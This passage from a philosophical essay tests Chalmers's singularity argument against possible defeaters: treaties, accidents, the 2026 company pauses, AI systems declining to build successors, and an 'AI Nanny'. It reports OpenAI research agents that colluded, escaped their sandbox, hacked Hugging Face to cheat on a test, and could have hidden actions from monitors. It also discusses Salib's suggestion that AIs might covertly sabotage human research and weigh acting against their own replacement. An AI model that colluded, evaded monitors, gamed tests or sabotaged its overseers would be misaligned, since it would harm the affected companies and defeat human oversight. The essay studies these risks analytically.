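Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip controls. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, although he also said people had to be careful with the technology. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that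 the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The two governments are therefore far from the MIRI proposal, which requires the United States and China to lead a global halt. The American president rejects global rules, and Xi has asked for coordination on safety but not for a halt. The incident channel is still a small step towards one condition for restraint in the game. If both sides reported accidents honestly, each would learn something about what the other's laboratories were doing, and they might come to share an estimate of the danger. Scher and colleagues also recommend starting with confidence-building and transparency, and adding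 restrictions later. A serious accident or strong evidence that AI+ was close could change what governments are willing to accept, though by the West Point reasoning the evidence might equally make them race harder.

### What a ban would do to Chalmers's prediction

Chalmers doubts that prevention could last indefinitely, and he has good reason to, because limits on compute weaken over time. But the MIRI agreement is meant to delay superintelligence and eventually allow it. Governments could lift it once researchers had a track record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and controls on misuse were in place, perhaps after several decades.

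The effect on Chalmers's prediction would depend on when the halt began. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds a human-level system that could automate AI research. A halt at that point would delay human-level AI, for which Chalmers's first premise allows centuries, so a 50-year pause would probably not make the prediction false. The same pause between AI+ and AI++ would use up most or all of the decades that his third premise allows.

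To prevent AI++ throughout Chalmers's window, a ban would have to survive many changes of government and probably several changes in how people build AI. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300. Governments could restore a collapsed ban, but only if nobody had built AI++ in the meantime.

A treaty is easy to identify as a cause of delay because it has a text, inspectors and a start date, but it is much harder to tell whether it prevented anything. A ban on large training runs and on research into general AI would also stop the experiments that could show whether more intelligent systems are better at designing their successors. Suppose the ban lasted a century and ended without AI++. A defender of Chalmers's argument could truthfully say that the work had been illegal, and a critic could say that it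 would have failed anyway. Neither would have better evidence than people had when the ban began.

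## The AI incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

Chalmers allows that AI systems might cause a disaster that ends technological progress. An AI accident could also stop progress without destroying much, if it frightened people into banning further work. In July 2026, AI systems built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their training. These events are the best evidence so far on whether accidents lead to restraint and how long it lasts.

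### Accidents as a route to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues count a ban among the main ways humanity might survive AI, but they see three obstacles to it. People do not agree that AI threatens their survival, its benefits tempt governments and laboratories, and each developer expects its rivals to carry on if it stops. People might still adopt a ban if they reason their way to it, AI systems persuade them, or accidents shock them into it.

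They think accidents are more promising than reflection because an accident could remove two of the obstacles. It would supply evidence of danger and give rivals something definite to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused the harm. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in a 2024 interview that industries had bent to the state's needs in the world wars because they understood there was an emergency, whereas AI had so far produced only "a line on a graph".

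An accident would lead to a ban only if AI were clearly the cause and there were no easy fix. Otherwise, people will be tempted to blame human error or to remove the faulty feature and continue. Larger accidents are more likely to bring about a ban but less likely to happen. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year but has not led to a general ban on the machines that cause it. The Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships, but only in 1937, which is well short of Chalmers's centuries. Cappelen and colleagues, who are concerned with thousands of years, admit that none of their examples has lasted nearly that long.

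In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a further reason to doubt that reflection would lead to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, one should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even if the whole series adds a great deal. For example, if each of a thousand releases carried a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 39%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept her point as a description of politics, but reply in *Responses to Critics* that an ideal decision-maker would notice that each year's work makes the next year's harder to stop, and that a rising risk must eventually cross the threshold.

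Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident could be both morally permissible and causally effective. She imagines a regulator who wants a ban, sees no political support for one, and so enforces safety rules loosely in the hope of an accident. This regulator would be using the victims as a mere means to protect other people. An equally lax regulator who only wanted economic growth would not be using them, at least if intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. But then nobody would be aiming for an accident severe enough to bring about a ban but not severe enough to threaten human survival, so humanity would be relying largely on luck.

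In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that the strategy would increase the risk of serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. There might also be no warning if a system with dangerous goals behaved well until it was powerful enough to act on them. They would rather use anger about jobs lost to automation to build support for a ban.

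Cappelen and colleagues answer that they propose to exploit accidents that happen, not to cause them. They add that this doesn't amount to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense either, which applies mainly to people who are expected to help and know they could have prevented the harm. This is a good defence of a campaigner who has a bill ready the day after an accident, but it doesn't cover Vredenburgh's regulator, whose job is to prevent accidents, and they don't discuss that case in their reply to her. On automation, they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban in any field, and they point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy.

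### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The AI systems that broke into it were agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a message for other agents in a service they shared, although they were supposed to work separately. Later that month some agents also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, but the people who handled the July outage did not know its significance.
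- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet.
- **11 July:** Agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Over the following days they spread to dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
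- **19–21 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on the 19th. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and made its involvement public the day after.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in were among those 198. The break-in did not improve their scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

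The incident meets one of Cappelen and colleagues' conditions well, because AI agents clearly caused it and no human directed the attack. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". But the harm was to computer systems and data, and most of the causes OpenAI identified looked fixable with better security, monitoring and training.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is the break-in, and the second is early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

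OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published *Pacing our model development*. Smaller training runs continued, and other work resumed as it met stricter security rules. In the post, the company stresses that it had not paused all research, all training or its products.

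Even so, OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its frontier research. Its new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Astra faced the strictest rules. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have critical hacking ability, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. Eleven days later, a significant part of the work involving Astra was still paused and could not resume until it met the new security standard. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure systems.

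In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found.

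Outside checks on these repairs are incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

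### Calls for a slowdown

A public letter had already asked people to prepare for the possibility of "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of the most advanced AI. It started a debate about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether to prepare for one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned that the agents had been sending messages for months without anyone noticing.

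On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who now say they support a slowdown, though they disagree about how to achieve it.

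Smaller companies objected that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expects whoever has the strongest model at the start of a freeze to dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere said much the same about a slowdown that companies arranged privately. Four customers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. If the courts agree, antitrust law could prevent companies from coordinating, leaving each to pause alone or wait for legislation.

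President Trump rejected a slowdown because of the competition with China, which he said was the only one "happy about it". Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, argued that the same rivalry was a reason to negotiate a freeze with China. Others questioned the companies' motives. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that most business customers don't use the newest models, so a developer can save billions in training costs and keep selling its existing models.

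These objections are about who would gain from a slowdown, and they could all be right even if the danger is real. They still matter for predicting whether companies will hold back, because those that pause partly for profit may resume when pausing stops being profitable.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in a second essay by Amodei, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

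This delay affected pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. He says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

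Smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, was transferring more than 100 others, and promised to extend the delay if security was still inadequate in January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the delay deserves little credit. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. It also released new models in September and November. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the October filing is evidence that the delay was real, but it does not show how much progress Anthropic gave up.

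Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable, though the company may use it for safety work. He wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor.

### Whether the pauses were defeaters

None of the pauses was a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because none prevented anyone from building more intelligent systems. Even if the whole industry had stopped for OpenAI's two weeks, its later 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks, one after another, the total would have been 67 days, which is less than 1% of twenty years and about 0.06% of three centuries. The actual effect was smaller because each company paused only part of its work while its rivals continued.

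The break-in also differed from the disasters on Chalmers's list. It destroyed no chip factories and killed no engineers, so people could still do everything they could before. If such an incident ever led to a permanent halt, it would be by changing what people wanted, which would make the defeater motivational.

Waiting periods would not prevent superintelligence either. In the earlier example of forty-nine generations, a 14-day wait per generation would add less than two years. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add about eight to twelve years, which fits within the decades that Chalmers allows for the step from AI+ to AI++. The delay could still be useful, because people would have time to examine each system before using it to build the next.

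On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal that comes closer to a defeater. UA.News reports that they suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit that people kept below AI++ would stop the series even though the capacity to continue it existed. The proposal is only a suggestion so far, and a flexible limit might rise as companies became more confident.

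### Whether restraint would last

No law required any of these pauses, which is the strongest evidence that restraint works. In the two-player game described earlier, a developer that thinks the danger is small does better by building, whatever its rival does. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gave up some of their progress while competitors carried on. Anthropic delayed pretraining without an accident of its own to prompt it. If a break-in that killed nobody could cause weeks of delay, a deadly accident might cause years of delay.

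Pauses might also grow longer if incidents kept happening. Suppose one serious incident happened each year, and each led to a pause twice as long as the last, starting with two weeks. The sixth pause would stop the work for 64 weeks, more than a year.

The events of 2026 do not show such a pattern. OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work than the first but ended after 11 days. Pauses may also not keep lengthening, because a successful pause prevents the incidents that justify pausing. After several quiet years, people who never experienced the accidents may see only the downsides of stopping, and the companies will probably have better safeguards to cite.

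The companies' reasons for pausing also suggest that restraint will not last. OpenAI wanted to make its research systems secure enough to continue, and it resumed work as the systems met the new standards. As Sterri and Skjelbred largely predicted, the company treated the incident as a set of faults to repair. The repairs may well have been sensible, but they prepare the company to train more capable models rather than to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic continues to race towards superintelligence with standards he considers badly inadequate.

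The case that restraint won't last is the stronger one, because Chalmers's conclusion fails only if nobody builds AI++ for centuries. The pauses are still evidence against the view that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. They are much weaker evidence of what would follow an accident that killed thousands of people, because nothing on that scale has happened.

The events of 2026 are therefore only a partial answer to Vredenburgh's question about accidents. As far as anyone has shown, nobody planned or tolerated the break-in to win support for a ban, so nobody used its victims as a mere means, but the break-in did not lead to a ban.

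### Predictions that defeat themselves

If a later and worse accident led to a ban, the argument for an intelligence explosion might be part of the reason. People might read it, conclude that the explosion would be dangerous, and prevent it. A prediction that fails because people act on it is self-defeating, and its failure does not show that the reasoning behind it was wrong. If a doctor tells a patient that she will die without an operation, and she has the operation and lives, the doctor has not made a mistake.

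It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a warning prevented a disaster or was exaggerated. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and there were few serious failures. Some people credited the repairs, while others thought the danger had been overstated. Comparing countries helped a little. Some that spent much less also had few problems, though they may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made elsewhere. A worldwide ban on building AI++ would leave no unrestricted country for comparison.

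Whether a ban is evidence about Chalmers's premises depends on why people imposed it. Suppose a reader gives the premises a 60% chance of being true, and an effective worldwide ban then prevents AI++. If the ban was equally likely whether or not the premises were true, she should stay at 60%. If it was twice as likely when they were true, for example because laboratories had begun to see each generation of AI design a better one, she should raise her estimate to 75%, even though AI++ never appeared.

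A ban in response to incidents like the one at Hugging Face would be closer to the first case. The break-in showed that agents could find security flaws, cooperate and act outside their instructions. They could do all of this even if more intelligent systems were no better at designing their successors, so such a ban would be little evidence for or against the proportionality thesis.

A defender of the argument can therefore call a failed prediction self-defeating only if there is independent evidence that belief in the explosion led people to prevent it. OpenAI's two pauses would not be such evidence even if they had lasted, because the reasons it gave were the escapes and its models' hacking ability. Anthropic's 14-day rule comes closer, since it restricts the use of new models to build better ones. If a much stricter version of that rule kept AI++ from ever being built, Good's claim that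 there would "unquestionably" be an explosion would be false, but Chalmers's hedged conclusion could still be true.

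## AI systems that decline to build their successors

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a human decision about how to use a new model, but once AI+ exists, the system's own aims may matter too. Chalmers suggests that AI+ systems might not build successors, either because people designed them not to or because they judge that doing so is against their own interests.

### Unwillingness by design

As a safety measure, Chalmers considers giving the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. Designers would study these systems and then decide whether to continue. The next generation could have the same aversion, so each step would need human approval. Chalmers calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is very far from foolproof. It would slow the explosion, but it would be a defeater only if people permanently withheld approval.

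The aversion might also fail in a crisis. Chalmers notes that saving the world might require a powerful successor immediately, and that this could override a system's other values. A more intelligent system might even reject the aversion as irrational, if Immanuel Kant was right that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view, on which a system of any intelligence can have any values. On that view, a designed aversion could survive any increase in intelligence, but a successor could also have any values, which gives an AI+ system a reason to be wary of building one.

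### Why an AI might fear its successor

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people, which has three premises:

- A system can combine any level of capability with any goal.
- Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources.
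- Alignment is hard.

None of these premises depends on who builds the system. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware the first AI runs on, and destroys the first AI when it tries to intervene. A paper clip maker that foresaw this would not have built the steel collector. Salib's argument requires only that such systems act as if they had fears and reasons, so his talk of them can be metaphorical.

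An AI seems to have one advantage over people, since it may be able to copy its goal into its successor. It could do this by reusing its own objective function, the formula that scores what a system does during training. But if the formula credits each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor will be a more capable rival. The two systems could instead share a single score that counts every clip either of them makes.

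Salib thinks even this would fail, because a system may not care about its score. In training, it can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, and there were always more chests than keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless. Similarly, the first paper clip AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor learned to value casting them. The successor would make more clips and score better, but it would be a failure by the standards of the AI that built it.

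To pass on its actual goals, the first AI would have to locate them among billions of parameters, which Salib considers one of the main obstacles to alignment for people as well. An AI that retrained itself would run the same risk as one that built a separate system. Salib points out that if retraining altered the AI's goals, the altered system would want to keep the new ones rather than undo the change.

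### Safer ways to improve

An AI could avoid retraining and run many exact copies of itself. Salib replies that if its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends into paperclips itself, every copy is a competitor. He expects goals to be self-centred because training rewards a system for what it does itself. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he has just argued that systems often learn goals that differ from what training rewards. A system rewarded for making paperclips might learn to value them whoever makes them, and it would then have much less to fear from its copies. Salib also notes that large organisations often act against the goals of their members, which is a better reason for an AI to be cautious about copying itself.

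Running on faster hardware should also leave an AI's goals largely intact. Salib answers that getting this hardware might require the AI to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that an AI running at very high speed might develop new priorities.

Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, so neither greater speed nor greater numbers would produce the next system in his series. But he also thinks the two might by themselves lead to something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. An AI+ system that was afraid to build a more intelligent successor might therefore come close to AI++ by these safer means.

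### Solving alignment first

A system that knew how to align its successor would have no reason to hold back from building it. According to Salib, whether an AI ever holds back therefore depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and solve alignment. In two of the six possible orders, the system recognises the risk first and waits until it can both build a better system and align it. In another, it improves itself until it notices the danger, then stops to work on alignment. In the remaining three, it solves alignment before it recognises the risk, so it never pauses.

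Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that the harder tasks include the easier ones. To improve itself deliberately, a system must know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That is nearly all it needs to know to see the danger. There seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned.

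The ranking is plausible, but it implies a pause of unknown length. If alignment would take human researchers 300 years and AI+ systems worked on it ten times as fast, they would finish in 30 years, which is within the decades Chalmers allows between AI+ and AI++. The pause would defeat his prediction only if systems more intelligent than any person failed to solve alignment for centuries. It would still count as a defeater and not a false premise, because the systems would have the capacity to build AI++ all along, though not an AI++ they could trust.

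### What the system has to lose

Salib's argument is about threats to an AI system's goals, so it is less vulnerable than it seems to the objection that some systems might not care whether they survive. He allows that a system might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities.

A greater problem is that some systems may have no goals that a successor could frustrate. A system that aims only to finish its current task, such as fixing the code for training the next model, has no stake in what that model does a year later. Salib sets aside tools that are unaware of their own goals because he is answering an argument about agents that improve themselves to achieve their goals, though he warns that people might use such tools to improve AI. Chalmers's argument doesn't allow this exclusion, because it requires only that each system create the next, for whatever reason.

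Even a system with long-term goals might risk building a successor. Suppose an AI+ system can achieve 20% of what it wants on its own, everything if it builds a loyal successor, and nothing if it builds a disloyal one. It should build only if the chance of loyalty is above 20%. But if its owners will replace it next year with a model that doesn't share its goals, it gains almost nothing by not building, and even a 5% chance of a loyal successor may be worth taking. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to build their own successors quickly.

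### Competition between systems

AI systems that would all prefer to stop building successors might keep doing so because they expect their rivals to continue. Salib thinks they could escape such a race more easily than people can. They might reveal their code to each other to prove their intentions, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first only a few systems may be capable of self-improvement.

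Salib acknowledges that revealing code helps only if the other system can understand it. In his argument, though, AI systems fear their successors partly because they can't read goals from a trained system's parameters. If they can't read their own goals, they probably can't read a rival's. Copies of one model avoid this difficulty, but competing companies train different models.

People would still try to build more advanced AI, so the systems might have to stop them too. Salib suggests that AI systems could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, or steer them into dead ends with misleading results. As with covert sabotage between states, people might mistake the resulting failures for evidence against the proportionality thesis, unless they found the planted bugs or caught the systems coordinating.

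### What current models show

Salib's evidence about AI systems comes from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could explain the risk arguments, including how they apply to one AI building another, but did not seem very good at machine learning research. Newer models are much better at research and help to build their successors when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on research automation show that both companies use their own models for a growing share of the work.

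Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems don't have their way at present, because people choose the projects and can retrain a model that refuses to help, so continued progress doesn't refute his prediction. The "absent defeaters" clause protects Chalmers's prediction in much the same way.

If a model helps build its successor when instructed to, that is weak evidence of what a system that sets its own aims would do. Developers train models to do what users ask, so today's models would probably help whether or not they would choose to build successors on their own. A model may also treat the work as an ordinary coding task without connecting it to any threat to its goals. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because the model might be repeating arguments from its training data, possibly including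 Salib's.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face are slightly better evidence, because they acted against OpenAI's wishes and cooperated to do it. But they were trying to cheat on a test, not to hold back the next model. A more informative experiment would let models choose among research projects, tell them truthfully that one would produce a successor with different goals, and check whether they avoided that project or secretly did it badly.

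If AI+ systems remain as obedient as developers want, whether they build successors will depend on what people tell them to do. Their own disinclination then hardly matters as a separate defeater.

### A single willing AI+

Chalmers imagines a proponent of the singularity replying that if people create even one AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems, motivational defeaters will be overcome and an explosion will be inevitable. He concedes that this may well be right if that system is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems come first, they may be able to control it and block the path to AI++.

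Salib's argument explains why AI systems that decline to build a successor might also want to stop a rival from building one. A rival's successor could threaten their goals as much as one they built themselves, so even systems that care nothing for people would have a reason to interfere. To succeed, they would have to notice the project in time and be powerful enough to stop it.

Coming first helps a willing AI+ less if its lead is short. If it needs a year to build its successor and a rival laboratory produces an unwilling AI+ after three months, the unwilling system has nine months to intervene. People might also switch the first system off or deny it chips. Calling the successor "inevitable" is therefore too strong even when the first AI+ is willing to build it, unless that AI+ can already protect itself and its supplies. But companies have commercial reasons to make their systems willing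 to do AI research, so the first AI+ is more likely to be willing than unwilling.

### The AI Nanny

Someone who wanted AI+ systems to restrain each other could deliberately build one for that purpose. AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which makes it AI+ but not AI++. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, and it would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

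Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could come about. The Nanny would neither build a successor before the handover nor let anyone else build one, so it combines disinclination with active prevention. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do increasing damage, and that people will be less and less able to monitor them. He dislikes being governed but compares the Nanny to government, which he thinks people need because of human nature and dangerous technology.

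Chalmers objects that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time people had built a Nanny at one level, an ordinary system would already exist at the next level and make the Nanny obsolete. If AI advanced by one level a year and the Nanny's special goals took two extra years to get right, ordinary systems would be two levels ahead.

Goertzel answers a similar worry by saying that the Nanny would supervise people as an intelligent person might supervise a room of chimps. That works only if the Nanny is in place before anyone builds a system that can match it. But a Nanny with robots and surveillance could perhaps restrain a slightly more intelligent system that had neither.

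Chalmers allows that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might finish first, but doubts that countries could coordinate well enough. He adds that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Governments could avoid the race by first halting all other advanced AI work, as in the MIRI draft, while exempting the Nanny. The treaty would then prevent AI++ at first, and the Nanny would later take over enforcing it.

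*Nanny AI* reports another objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to make safe, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals while redesigning itself. But its designers would still have to specify those goals correctly, and its resistance to changing them would make mistakes hard to fix. Goertzel would also program it to listen when thoughtful people say it has misunderstood its goals, though he admits that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

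A Nanny that took over in 2080 and stepped aside in 2280 would delay AI++ far beyond the decades Chalmers allows after AI+, but AI++ could still arrive within his overall window of centuries. The 2012 paper also considers a Nanny that would block the singularity forever. If it worked, AI++ would never arrive, and people could easily identify the defeater because it would control the world's surveillance systems and robots.

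## Obstacles nobody has listed

If an AI Nanny or a treaty stopped the series of ever more intelligent systems, everyone would know why it had stopped. Suppose instead that by 2310 laboratories have had chips, power, money and permission for two centuries. They built AI+ long ago, but AI++ has not followed, and nobody knows why.

A defender who blames an unknown defeater fails Pietroski and Rey's test, because the failure itself is the only evidence that the defeater exists. But suppose researchers later find that the failure occurred because AI systems lose ability when they learn mainly from text written by other AI systems, and people now write too little to prevent this. This cause is real and has other effects, so it passes the test. A defender of Chalmers's argument can call it a shortage of human writing, which is a situational defeater, while a critic can call it a limit on what AI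 systems can learn from each other, which makes the amplification premise false.

The two sides can't agree beforehand on whether an obstacle nobody has thought of would count as a defeater, as they could for energy or money. The defender can decide once the result is known, and has an obvious motive to call the obstacle a defeater, because that saves the argument. The charge that the argument can't be refuted is hardest to answer here, because even a well-documented obstacle wouldn't settle whether the argument was wrong.

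### A car that will not start

People are poor at judging how much a list of possible problems leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram engineers use to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, and its possible causes branch below it.

Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged on each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches missing.

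Cars break down for the same reasons whatever the diagram shows, so people with a shortened tree should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree gave that branch 7.8%. Based on their estimates, people whose tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism should have given it 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0%. People whose tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems should have given it 61.1%, but they gave it 22.7%. Participants moved about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems" in the first case and just over a quarter in the second, and spread the rest over the other branches they could see.

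Asking people to think about what the tree left out helped only partly, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. *Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two branches.

Later work revised the explanation for this result more than the result itself. The psychologists Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people who can't find a branch for the battery may reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, so some of the probability that seemed to vanish had only moved to a neighbouring category. But in the same year Dubé-Rioux and Russo found similar neglect among hospitality managers who judged why a restaurant might fail, and they attributed much of it to the managers not thinking of the missing causes. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler explained such results with a general theory that spelling out an event's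 parts makes it seem more probable. Their participants put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Someone who considers Chalmers's four kinds of defeater (disasters, shortages, disinclination and prevention) may likewise feel that little else could go wrong. If she gives "something else" a 10% probability, the car experiments suggest that she might have given the missing items about 30% had they been listed. The comparison is loose, because mechanics know nearly all the reasons cars fail to start, whereas nobody has a complete list of the obstacles to AI++. Listing wars, pandemics and asteroids separately could also make disasters as a whole seem more likely than they are.

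### The catch-all hypothesis

The same gap makes it hard to apply Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. To use it, one has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if each possible hypothesis were true, including hypotheses nobody has formulated. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony grouped these unformulated hypotheses under the name "catch-all hypothesis", which is only the claim that every hypothesis anyone has seriously proposed is false.

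Shimony wanted scientists to give the catch-all a substantial probability, so they would stay open to new theories. But the catch-all predicts nothing definite. Nobody can say how likely a comet is to return in 76 years if some theory other than Newton's is true, because the answer depends on which theory. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists compare the named hypotheses only with each other, since the catch-all then cancels out. This lets them say that one theory is ten times as probable as another, but not that either is probable.

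A reader of Chalmers can't avoid the catch-all in this way, because she wants to know whether AI++ will arrive. Suppose she thinks there is a 55% chance that it will arrive by 2310 and a 25% chance that an obstacle she can name will prevent this. The remaining 20% is her catch-all, which she splits into 5% for an unlisted defeater and 15% for an unlisted reason why a premise is false.

If 2310 comes without AI++ or any of the obstacles she named, the probability of her catch-all rises from 20% to 100%. If the failure was equally likely under both parts of the catch-all, it gives her no evidence about which was responsible, and the split stays at 25% for a defeater and 75% for a false premise. A defender who then blames an unknown defeater is only repeating what he already believed, and if he never wrote down a split, he can choose one that suits him.

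Evidence about how the attempts failed is more useful. Suppose dozens of well-funded groups tried different methods and all stalled at the same level. If that pattern is three times as likely given a false premise as given a defeater, her probability of a defeater falls from 25% to 10%.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often failed to think of the theory their successors came to accept. They frequently choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. They may not have thought of it, a risk Stanford calls "the problem of unconceived alternatives".

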